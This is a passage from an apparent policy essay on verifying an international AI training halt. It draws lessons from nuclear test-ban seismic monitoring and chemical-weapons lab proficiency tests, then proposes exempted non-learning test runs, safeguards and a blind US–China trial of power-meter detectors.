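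Seismologists can recognise most mining blasts because miners set off many charges in sequence, close to the surface. According to the Department of Energy's account, this method depends on how miners work rather than on any basic property of chemical explosives. A state could arrange a blast differently. Using a power meter to detect the regular steps of training has a similar weakness, because developers can change how they train.

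The similarity of the signals was also useful, because seismologists could calibrate stations with chemical explosions instead of nuclear ones in regions where nobody had tested a nuclear weapon. But researchers could establish that this substitution worked only because they had recordings of nuclear and chemical explosions in the same rock. An AI verifier who wants to substitute another job for training would likewise have to compare that job's signal with the signal from real training on the same equipment.

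Measurements close to the explosion looked more promising for telling nuclear and chemical explosions apart. About 500 metres away, sensors recorded an electromagnetic pulse from an earlier nuclear test within 5 milliseconds of detonation. The pulse from the chemical explosion was broader and came 10 to 15 milliseconds after detonation. The researchers did not know what caused either pulse, and they compared only two explosions.

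Radioactive gas is much stronger evidence of a nuclear test. To study how gas escapes from an underground test, the researchers placed bottles of two harmless gases, sulphur hexafluoride and helium-3, with the explosive. Falling air pressure at the surface draws gas up through cracks in the rock over days to months. By tracking the harmless gases, the researchers could learn when and where inspectors should take samples, without releasing radioactive material.

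Monitors must also rule out earthquakes. In *The Non-Proliferation Experiment recorded at the Pinedale Seismic Research Facility*, Carr tested five ways to distinguish earthquakes from explosions, using recordings from a station in Wyoming. Four of the five separated nuclear tests from four earthquakes at or near the Nevada site. When she added 29 earthquakes from elsewhere in the western United States, only one method still worked, though it classed two small Wyoming earthquakes as explosions. That method compared the strength of waves travelling through the Earth with that of waves along its surface. Kimpson's workload classifiers, fitted to another group's recordings, failed in much the same way on some of his own.

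Researchers ran the Source Physics Experiments to find out why explosions produce the waves they do. *The Source Physics Experiment on Seismic Waves Generated by Explosions* emphasizes shear waves, which shake the ground sideways. Earthquakes produce strong shear waves because blocks of rock slide past each other. An explosion that pushed evenly in all directions would produce none at its source, but real explosions do. Sandia National Laboratories' *Earthquake or underground explosion?* describes six chemical explosions in granite between 2010 and 2016, followed by four in dry, loose sediment in 2018 and 2019. Engineers used one borehole for each series so the same sensors could record explosions of different sizes. The charges ranged from about 90 kilograms to 50 tons, and researchers can compare the results with records of old nuclear tests.

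*New Nevada experiments aim to improve monitoring of nuclear explosions* (2024) describes another chemical explosion in October 2023, the first in a series to test computer simulations against seismic, gas, sound and electromagnetic measurements. More than 30 years after the last American nuclear test, researchers were still learning about the signals that monitors rely on.

### Trials of the network and the inspectors

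North Korea's nuclear tests gave the network real explosions to detect. The yields below are estimates by Yao and colleagues, reproduced in core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. The station counts come from the Arms Control Association for 2006 and the CTBTO for the later tests.

| Test | Estimated yield | Stations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 0.48 kilotons | 22 seismic, 1 for radioactive material |
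| February 2013 | 13.5 ± 4.1 kilotons | 94 seismic, 2 for low-frequency sound |
| September 2017 | 109 ± 49 kilotons | More than 100 of all types |

The other tests, one in 2009 and two in 2016, had estimated yields of 7.7, 11.4 and 18.0 kilotons. The improvement after 2006 was due partly to larger explosions and partly to more stations, since the network was about 60 per cent complete for the first test. The CTBTO (2013) also narrowed the probable area of the test site from 880 square kilometres in 2006 to 181 in 2013.

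These tests showed that the network could detect real explosions, but confirming that they were nuclear was harder. In 2013 the CTBTO sent its member states seismic data before North Korea announced the explosion. A month later, its stations had still found no radioactive gas from the test, though stations in Japan and Russia eventually detected radioactive xenon. According to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*, an explosion can be classified as nuclear only after such a detection. The size of the explosions was also uncertain. The estimate for the 2017 test ranges from about 61 to 158 kilotons, so it could not have established whether the explosion complied with a 150-kiloton limit.

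Six detections in six tests are too few to establish a high detection rate. Five of the tests took place under the same mountain, and North Korea was not trying to keep them secret. The American goal in 1994 was to detect explosions of a few kilotons that a state was hiding, which would have magnitudes of only 2.5 to 3.0. The smallest North Korean test had a magnitude of 4.1, so its seismic waves were roughly 13 to 40 times as strong.

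A country can hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. The United States studied this method while nuclear tests were still legal. In 1964 it used a 5.3-kiloton explosion to create a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, and later exploded a smaller nuclear device inside it. North Korea's tests could not replace this kind of experiment, which tests monitoring against deliberate concealment.

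If the treaty enters into force, member states will be able to request inspections of suspicious sites. Until then, the CTBTO can only practise, as EARTH Magazine's *On-site inspections* explains. In 2014 it held its largest exercise up to that time, the Integrated Field Exercise, near the Dead Sea in Jordan. Inspectors had to find out whether an invented country, Maridia, had carried out a nuclear test. The Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* reports that 40 inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows. They used 15 of the 17 permitted techniques and had 30 days, compared with up to 130 in a real inspection.

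In a preliminary verdict, the head of the evaluation team judged the exercise successful "on its own terms" and better than the previous one, in Kazakhstan in 2008, according to the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*. An exercise like this can show whether teams, equipment and procedures work together. It is weaker evidence of how an inspection would go in a hostile host country, because the organisers wrote the scenario and the real host country wanted the exercise to succeed.

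The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tests a different part of verification by sending laboratories samples without telling them which chemicals the samples contain. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a test in which laboratories had 15 days to analyse six samples. Under OPCW rules, a laboratory automatically fails if it reports a chemical that could not be in the sample. Missing a chemical is less serious. Laboratories in Algeria and Belgium each received a B after missing one (OPCW, 2025).

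The tests catch real errors. In one round published by the OPCW (2022), eleven laboratories received As and three failed because they reported chemicals that were not present. An approved laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests. If it falls short, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its approval, and stops sending it real samples to analyse (OPCW, 2022). The tests have been easier than real casework in one respect. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* notes that laboratories knew which container was the blank, whereas real samples would come in three unidentified containers.

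Blind scoring of AI detectors would work on the same principle. But automatic failure after one false alarm makes more sense for a laboratory with six samples than for a power meter that gives a result every five minutes.

### How far the precedent applies to AI training

Each kind of evidence answered a different doubt about nuclear monitoring, and some are easier to reproduce for AI than others.

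| Doubt | Nuclear evidence | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate are estimates of size? | Archives and jointly measured explosions | Recordings of large runs, of which few are usable |
| Can monitors distinguish a violation from legal activity? | Chemical explosions and earthquakes; radioactive gas for confirmation | Permitted work and small training runs; no equivalent of the gas |
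| Does the network detect real events? | North Korea's tests | None at treaty scale |
| Can inspectors work together on site? | Exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan | Mock inspections of data centres |
| Do analysts identify evidence correctly? | Blind laboratory tests | Blind scoring of recordings |

The most important difference between test-ban monitoring and AI workload verification is that the physics of explosions does not change. A recording from 1965 can still help a seismologist today, whereas a new training method can make a detector obsolete within a few years. Even so, formulas based on Nevada tests gave wrong answers in Alaska because the rock was different. A data centre's wiring, batteries and power supplies similarly affect its signal, and an operator can replace them much more easily than a state can change the rock at its test site.

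Nuclear monitors also had far more examples than AI monitors do. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* counts 2,058. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted about 500 of them in the 14 years between the threshold treaty's effective date and its ratification. Fewer than 100 AI training runs had passed the proposed ceiling by mid-2025.

The threshold treaty's two-year delay before taking effect also allowed both countries to test large weapons before the limit applied. Advance notice of an AI halt could cause a similar rush. That would give verifiers more training runs to record, but it would also let developers finish some of the models the halt was meant to prevent.

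Seismic monitoring also depends less on site access than data-centre monitoring does. Seismic stations can record an explosion from another continent without the consent of the country responsible, so several governments and universities can build independent archives, and a state cannot easily falsify them all. A power meter or network tap has to be at the data centre, where the operator can refuse access.

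Training also leaves no equivalent of radioactive xenon, which can confirm a suspected nuclear test weeks later. The finished model is direct evidence of training, but the operator can copy, encrypt and move the file.

AI verifiers should be able to test their tools on a closer match to the real signal than the Non-Proliferation Experiment provided, since its chemical explosion only imitated a nuclear one. Small training runs remain legal and use the same chips and calculations as large ones. A larger job could also do the calculations of training and discard the result. These tests would still not show whether an operator could disguise a real run.

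## Exempted test runs during a halt

Testing a detector requires the signal that large-scale training produces, but not the trained model. A halt could therefore allow limited test runs on full-size clusters. These runs might be very short, discard everything learned, repeat a standard benchmark, or retrain an existing model. The most drastic option is to supervise a run above the ceiling and then destroy the weights.

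### How much fits under the ceiling

An H100 in a well-run training job performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed. A run on N chips for t seconds therefore performs about

N × t × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

At this rate, 100,000 chips perform 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in ten minutes and reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ in about seven hours. At full rated speed they would reach it in under three hours.

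| Chips | FLOP in ten minutes | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.2 minutes | 6.9 hours |

The ceiling is about 29,000 chip-days. A tester can use a huge cluster for an afternoon or 1,000 chips for a month, but not a huge cluster for a month.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a run on 100,000 chips would need no approval if it lasted less than about four minutes. Between four minutes and the seven-hour limit, it would need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors, but no exemption. For models older than the treaty, the draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about 42 minutes. A run that exceeded its limit would need a special exemption agreed by the parties. Inspectors should probably count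 every test at the chips' rated speed, because otherwise the operator could get extra training by running more efficiently than it had declared.

A ten-minute test run is barely long enough for some detectors. The power-meter method of Kimpson and colleagues scores five-minute windows and needs at least two to raise an alarm, so a ten-minute run tests it only if the signal is very clear. A detector that needs several hours of evidence would fail such a test even if it could easily catch a real run in time.

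### What benchmark runs already provide

Companies already make short training runs on thousands of chips to show how fast their hardware is. The industry group MLCommons organises a set of standard tests called MLPerf Training. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the tests measure how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. In the June 2026 round, MLCommons (2026) received results from 95 systems, 60 per cent of which used more than one server.

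In the November round, NVIDIA (2026) used 10,240 of its GB300 GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The run took 1.38 minutes, according to IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report that also lists results for smaller clusters. The table also includes a Llama 3.1 result that NVIDIA published from the June round. The results don't include FLOP counts, so the last two columns are rough estimates. One assumes the H100's 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second for every chip, and the other assumes ten times as much because the newer chips are much faster.

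| Benchmark | Chips | Minutes | FLOP, low estimate | FLOP, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 10,240 GB300 GPUs | 1.38 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 8,192 Google TPUs | 1.70 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 256 GB300 GPUs | 31.96 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5 | 1,024 Rubin GPUs | 10.44 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
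| Llama 3.1 405B pretraining | 8,192 GB200 GPUs | 7.07 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²² |

Every run is far below the ceiling, and only the high estimate for Llama 3.1 exceeds the draft treaty's threshold for requiring approval. A verifier could therefore ask for most of these runs during a halt without changing the treaty.

The runs would not produce a useful new model either. The DeepSeek-V3 test loads a saved checkpoint and stops when the model's error on held-out text falls to 3.6 (MLCommons, 2026). At that error, the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 37 (e^3.6) equally likely tokens, which is much worse than a finished frontier model.

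The tests also cover several kinds of training that a detector needs to recognise, including training with LoRA. The new reinforcement-learning test is especially useful because generation and learning run at the same time, which makes it one of the harder cases for a power meter. Google ran it on 640 of its chips, and the training chips waited for less than 3 per cent of the 18-minute run.

The runs at different sizes could supply much of a scaling test. CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 GPUs in 5.54, 3.09 and 2.02 minutes, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). Four times as many chips made the run only 2.7 times as fast. The larger clusters presumably lost time to communication or needed more training text to reach the target, and either could alter the signal. A verifier with a meter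 at the site could measure how the signal differed across the three runs.

The main weakness of the benchmarks is that companies compete to finish them quickly, so the fastest run in the table ends before Kimpson and colleagues' detector has filled a single window. A verifier would therefore have to reload the starting checkpoint and repeat the run many times. MLCommons already requires repeats to average out noise, with ten for each configuration in a smaller test of a 21-billion-weight model (MLCommons, 2026). Even 10,240 chips are few by current standards. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) compares the largest entries with xAI's Colossus 2, which has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips.

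### Training that discards its updates

A *non-learning run* performs the computation of training without producing a new model. The chips go through every stage of a training step, but the weights never change. The simplest way to arrange this is to set η, the length of each move, to zero:

w_new = w_old − 0 × ḡ = w_old

The chip still reads every weight and gradient and writes every weight back, so it does the same work as in a real update. The alternative, restoring a saved copy after each step, would add memory traffic that real training does not have.

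Kimpson's November 2026 study of the signature check included training that discards every update. The check flagged every window of this training, as it did for training that kept its updates. Kimpson concludes that an alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model. The result also means that testers can use a non-learning run as a positive control for this kind of check. If the monitor raises no alarm during such a run, something is wrong with the monitor.

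This does not establish that a non-learning run and a real training run produce similar signals. The signature check flags anything undeclared, so it would flag a non-learning run even if its trace looked nothing like training. A better test would be to train a classifier to distinguish recordings of the two. If it did no better than guessing, the non-learning run would be a good substitute for the real one, at least for detectors that use the same signal. Others could try this now on Kimpson's published recordings.

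His evidence also comes from a single GPU, which had no other chips to exchange gradients with. On a cluster, chips exchange gradients before the update, so discarding the update should leave the exchange intact. That is a good reason to expect the result to hold at scale, but somebody still has to measure it on a few hundred chips.

Non-learning runs have two advantages over very short ones. They can last for weeks on a full cluster, and they give a cheating operator little to steal. An operator could secretly save the gradients, but every gradient would come from the same unchanged weights w₀. The most it could do with T of them is to compute

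w₀ − η (ḡ₁ + ḡ₂ + … + ḡ_T)

which is a single very large training step. Real training works because the chips compute each gradient after applying the previous updates.

The operator might also cheat by leaving the learning rate η above zero. Observers can check for this because the weights should stay identical throughout the run if η is zero. They can ask for the weights' hash at random moments and recompute a few gradients from the original model. An operator could show them an unchanged copy of the model while training a second one, but it would have to do both sets of computation on the same chips, so the run would take about twice as long as it should.

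Test runs will still differ from real training in some ways. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, which parts of the model handle each token changes as the model learns, and this shifts work between chips. Testers can reduce this difference by using weights from several stages of an old training run.

### Retraining an old model

A verifier can also have an operator repeat part of a past training run. LLM360, for example, saved checkpoints while training its K2 model. The operator would load one of them, train on the same text for a few hours and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding would keep the weights from matching exactly, but the error on a fixed set of texts should be nearly the same. A much lower error would suggest that the operator had changed the data or the method.

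An exempted test run is a real training run with a known answer, on any chips the tester chooses. It can therefore show what training looks like on hardware released after the halt began, which archives cannot. It adds little to anyone's capabilities as long as the model is old and already public.

Size is the main constraint. Retraining all of Llama 3 405B would use more than 35 times the compute allowed under the ceiling, and a test of a few hours on 100,000 chips would exceed the draft treaty's stricter limit for existing models. A verifier could instead train an old design from random weights, which would fall under the ordinary ceiling. The operator would then have a new copy of a model, though it might have been allowed to train that model anyway.

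### A run above the ceiling

Fully reproducing a banned run in a test requires actually carrying one out. A week of training on 100,000 chips would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 24 times the ceiling. Observers would watch the run from start to finish and then destroy the weights.

An exempted training run above the ceiling could reveal unexpected events that occur in long runs and that no substitute includes, but the case against allowing one is stronger, at least early in a halt. If the trained model was not successfully destroyed, the test would have produced what the treaty bans. One run would also add only one independent trial to the evidence. A week-long non-learning run on the same cluster would produce nearly the same signal at much lower risk. The parties should probably consider a run above the ceiling only if smaller tests had shown that non-learning runs give a different signal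 from real ones. Even then, they could reload the starting weights every few hours so that no model received more than a small part of the training.

### Safeguards

The verifier should choose the training text and the starting weights so that the operator cannot use a test to improve its own model. The verifier could use old public text, but text with its words in random order is safer. A model can learn little from it beyond which words are common, so the resulting weights would be almost worthless if stolen. Scrambled text requires the same operations as normal text, but the power a chip draws depends partly on the numbers it multiplies, so the tester should first compare the two kinds of text on a small cluster.

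Fixed data also makes the run easier to check. A test that uses public code and weights and the verifier's own text contains no secrets, so it does not need the mutually trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart want for re-running declared work. Any party can re-run a sample of the steps on its own chips.

A cap on total exempted computation stops many harmless tests from adding up to a harmful one. The parties could set it at 10²⁴ FLOP per state per year, equal to the training ceiling. Even if a state secretly combined all its tests into one model, that model would be no larger than the treaty could have permitted. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar cap, which lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most restricted chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

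The ban on exporting weights has to be enforced physically. DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per weight, takes up 671 gigabytes, which could be copied out over a 1-gigabyte-per-second connection in about 11 minutes. Observers therefore need to disconnect the cluster from outside networks before the test starts. The run can save its checkpoints to disks the observers bring, so the power trace still includes the dips during saves.

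Cutting the power then erases what is left in the chips' working memory, and the observers can take away or crush the disks. Overwriting all the memory and checking the result would avoid a shutdown, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says such wipes may be impractical. The observers can confirm only that the copies they know about were destroyed. Hiding another copy would require engineers' help, however, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective at uncovering violations.

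Observers from rival states would attend the tests so that both sides find the result credible. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements require a state to demonstrate its own compliance while checking everyone else's. In a joint trial, each state would host tests and observe the other's, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their two nuclear explosions in 1988. The observers would count the chips, check the seals and witness the deletion. Harack and colleagues also describe a tension between transparency and security. It applies here even when the model is public, because visitors would learn how a rival builds and runs its clusters. States may therefore prefer to host trials at commercial sites with no military work.

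### Objections

Critics of exempting test runs from a halt will mainly worry about loopholes. An operator might pass off a forbidden run as a test, or start one during a test, when everybody expects the detector to raise an alarm. Passing off a forbidden run as a test is hard if observers control the data and re-run some of the steps. Starting one during a test requires spare chips, so the test should occupy the whole cluster or observers should disconnect the unused part. Governments might also gradually add new categories of exempted work. A cap on the total amount of exempted work helps with this, because each new category would have to fit under the same cap.

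Tests also let engineers practise. Making 100,000 chips work in step is a skill, and a state that ran dozens of trials might be better prepared to break the treaty or to resume training when it ended. Using standard benchmark code reduces how much engineers learn. MLCommons lets companies tune only three settings in its test of the 21-billion-weight model, and a trial could fix those as well. But no safeguard prevents the operator from learning how reliable its newest cluster is. Engineers would keep much of this knowledge during a halt anyway, since serving a large model also takes thousands of chips.

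It would be more damaging for the operator to learn what the detector can and cannot detect, because knowing which disguises got through would show it how to cheat. The operator should therefore learn only whether the detector passed, and only after the whole trial. A state that hosts a trial may still refuse to accept a detector whose failures it isn't allowed to examine. An outside panel could examine them, but it would have to keep the details secret from both governments.

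The objection that short runs miss the breakdowns of real training is weaker for big clusters, because more chips means more faults. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 100,000-chip cluster would have one about every half hour, or about 14 in a seven-hour run. Engineers can also disconnect a server or slow one down on purpose. Gradual changes are harder to reproduce. Observing them takes longer runs, which are legal on about 1,000 chips. Non-learning runs could cover full clusters, but neither kind of run would include every change that developers make to a real model over several weeks.

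The hardest objection to answer is that a staged run does not test an operator who is really trying to hide. A host that planned to cheat might make its test runs easy to detect, so that the detector passed, and save a quieter method for later. It would also choose a different kind of site. Scher and Thiergart expect a state breaking a ban on large runs to do so covertly, for instance by spreading the training across many clusters, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of a cluster's size.

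An independent red team can answer part of this objection. The team would design disguised workloads and run them on the host's cluster under the same safeguards as any other test, and its members would earn rewards for runs that the detector missed. Some tests should link separate clusters. The red team's tests would give the verifier evidence of how the detector performs against a skilled, motivated opponent, but not against methods that a state has developed in secret. A pass would therefore show only that the detector can catch disguises like those the team tried.

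### A joint blind trial

Suppose the United States and China each offer two clusters of 20,000 chips as fast as an H100, and one cluster in each country has power smoothing. Inspectors have fitted a power meter at the input to each cluster. A trial lasts 60 days and has eight three-hour slots per cluster each day, which gives 960 slots in each country.

The chips perform 8.6 × 10²² FLOP in one slot of training, which is just under a tenth of the ceiling and below the draft treaty's lower limit for existing models. A detector that raises the alarm by the end of the slot would leave inspectors more than 30 hours to stop a real run before it reached the ceiling.

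| What the cluster does | Slots in each country |
|---|---|
| Training with its updates discarded | 114 |
| Real training of an old model | 10 |
| Offline inference with similar average power | 124 |
| Ordinary service to users | 712 |

The ten slots of real training use 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total, which keeps each country within its yearly cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. They test whether real training gives the detector the same signal as non-learning runs. The 114 non-learning slots use almost ten times the cap, but they produce no model if the safeguards work. If the safeguards failed, the operator would gain at most three hours of training on any one model, because each slot starts from fresh weights.

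The red team disguises half of the training slots. Each slot uses a different combination of model, software and layout, because repeating a set-up would provide less evidence. Some slots involve reinforcement learning, and some spread one job over both of the country's clusters.

A custodian sets the schedule at random and gives both governments a hash of it before the first day. The engineers at each site get their instructions an hour before a slot. American analysts monitor the Chinese clusters, and Chinese analysts monitor the American ones. They see only the meter readings, work away from the sites and may not contact the observers there. Some slots run offline inference, so the analysts can't infer that a cluster is training just because it has stopped serving users. They freeze the detector before the trial and submit one verdict for each slot.

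To pass in a country, the detector must miss no more than two of the 124 training slots. If the trials are independent, this shows a detection rate of at least 95 per cent for this mix of runs. A simpler rule of no misses in 59 would need fewer training slots but would often fail good detectors. A detector that catches 99 per cent of runs would pass only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent under the longer test. The two permitted misses also cannot involve the same disguise, because an operator who found a weakness would use it every time.

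The analysts may raise one false alarm in the other 836 slots. These slots total only about 0.29 of a cluster-year, so even zero false alarms could not show that they occur less than once a year. Showing that would require longer monitoring of permitted work.

The training slots use about 7.4 million chip-hours in each country. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, they cost about $15 million, which is small for a cluster of this size. Persuading companies to interrupt their service every few hours may be harder than paying for the slots.

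If the detector fails, the custodian would reveal only the type of failure, such as missed reinforcement learning or missed runs at sites with smoothing. The repaired detector would then go through a new trial with new set-ups. The yearly cap leaves room for one more slot of real training in each country, so a second trial in the same year would depend almost entirely on non-learning runs. That would be acceptable only if the first trial had shown that non-learning runs were a good substitute for real training.

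In the meantime, inspectors could not rely on the meter at any site where it had failed. They could add probes to individual chips, move the meter behind the smoothing equipment or divide the cluster into small groups with limited traffic between them. If none of these gave enough assurance, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the chips to be switched off. A government that wanted to keep its data centres running would have a strong reason to help fix the detector, but also a reason to press for an easier test. The parties should therefore agree on the pass mark and the consequences of failure before anyone sees a result.
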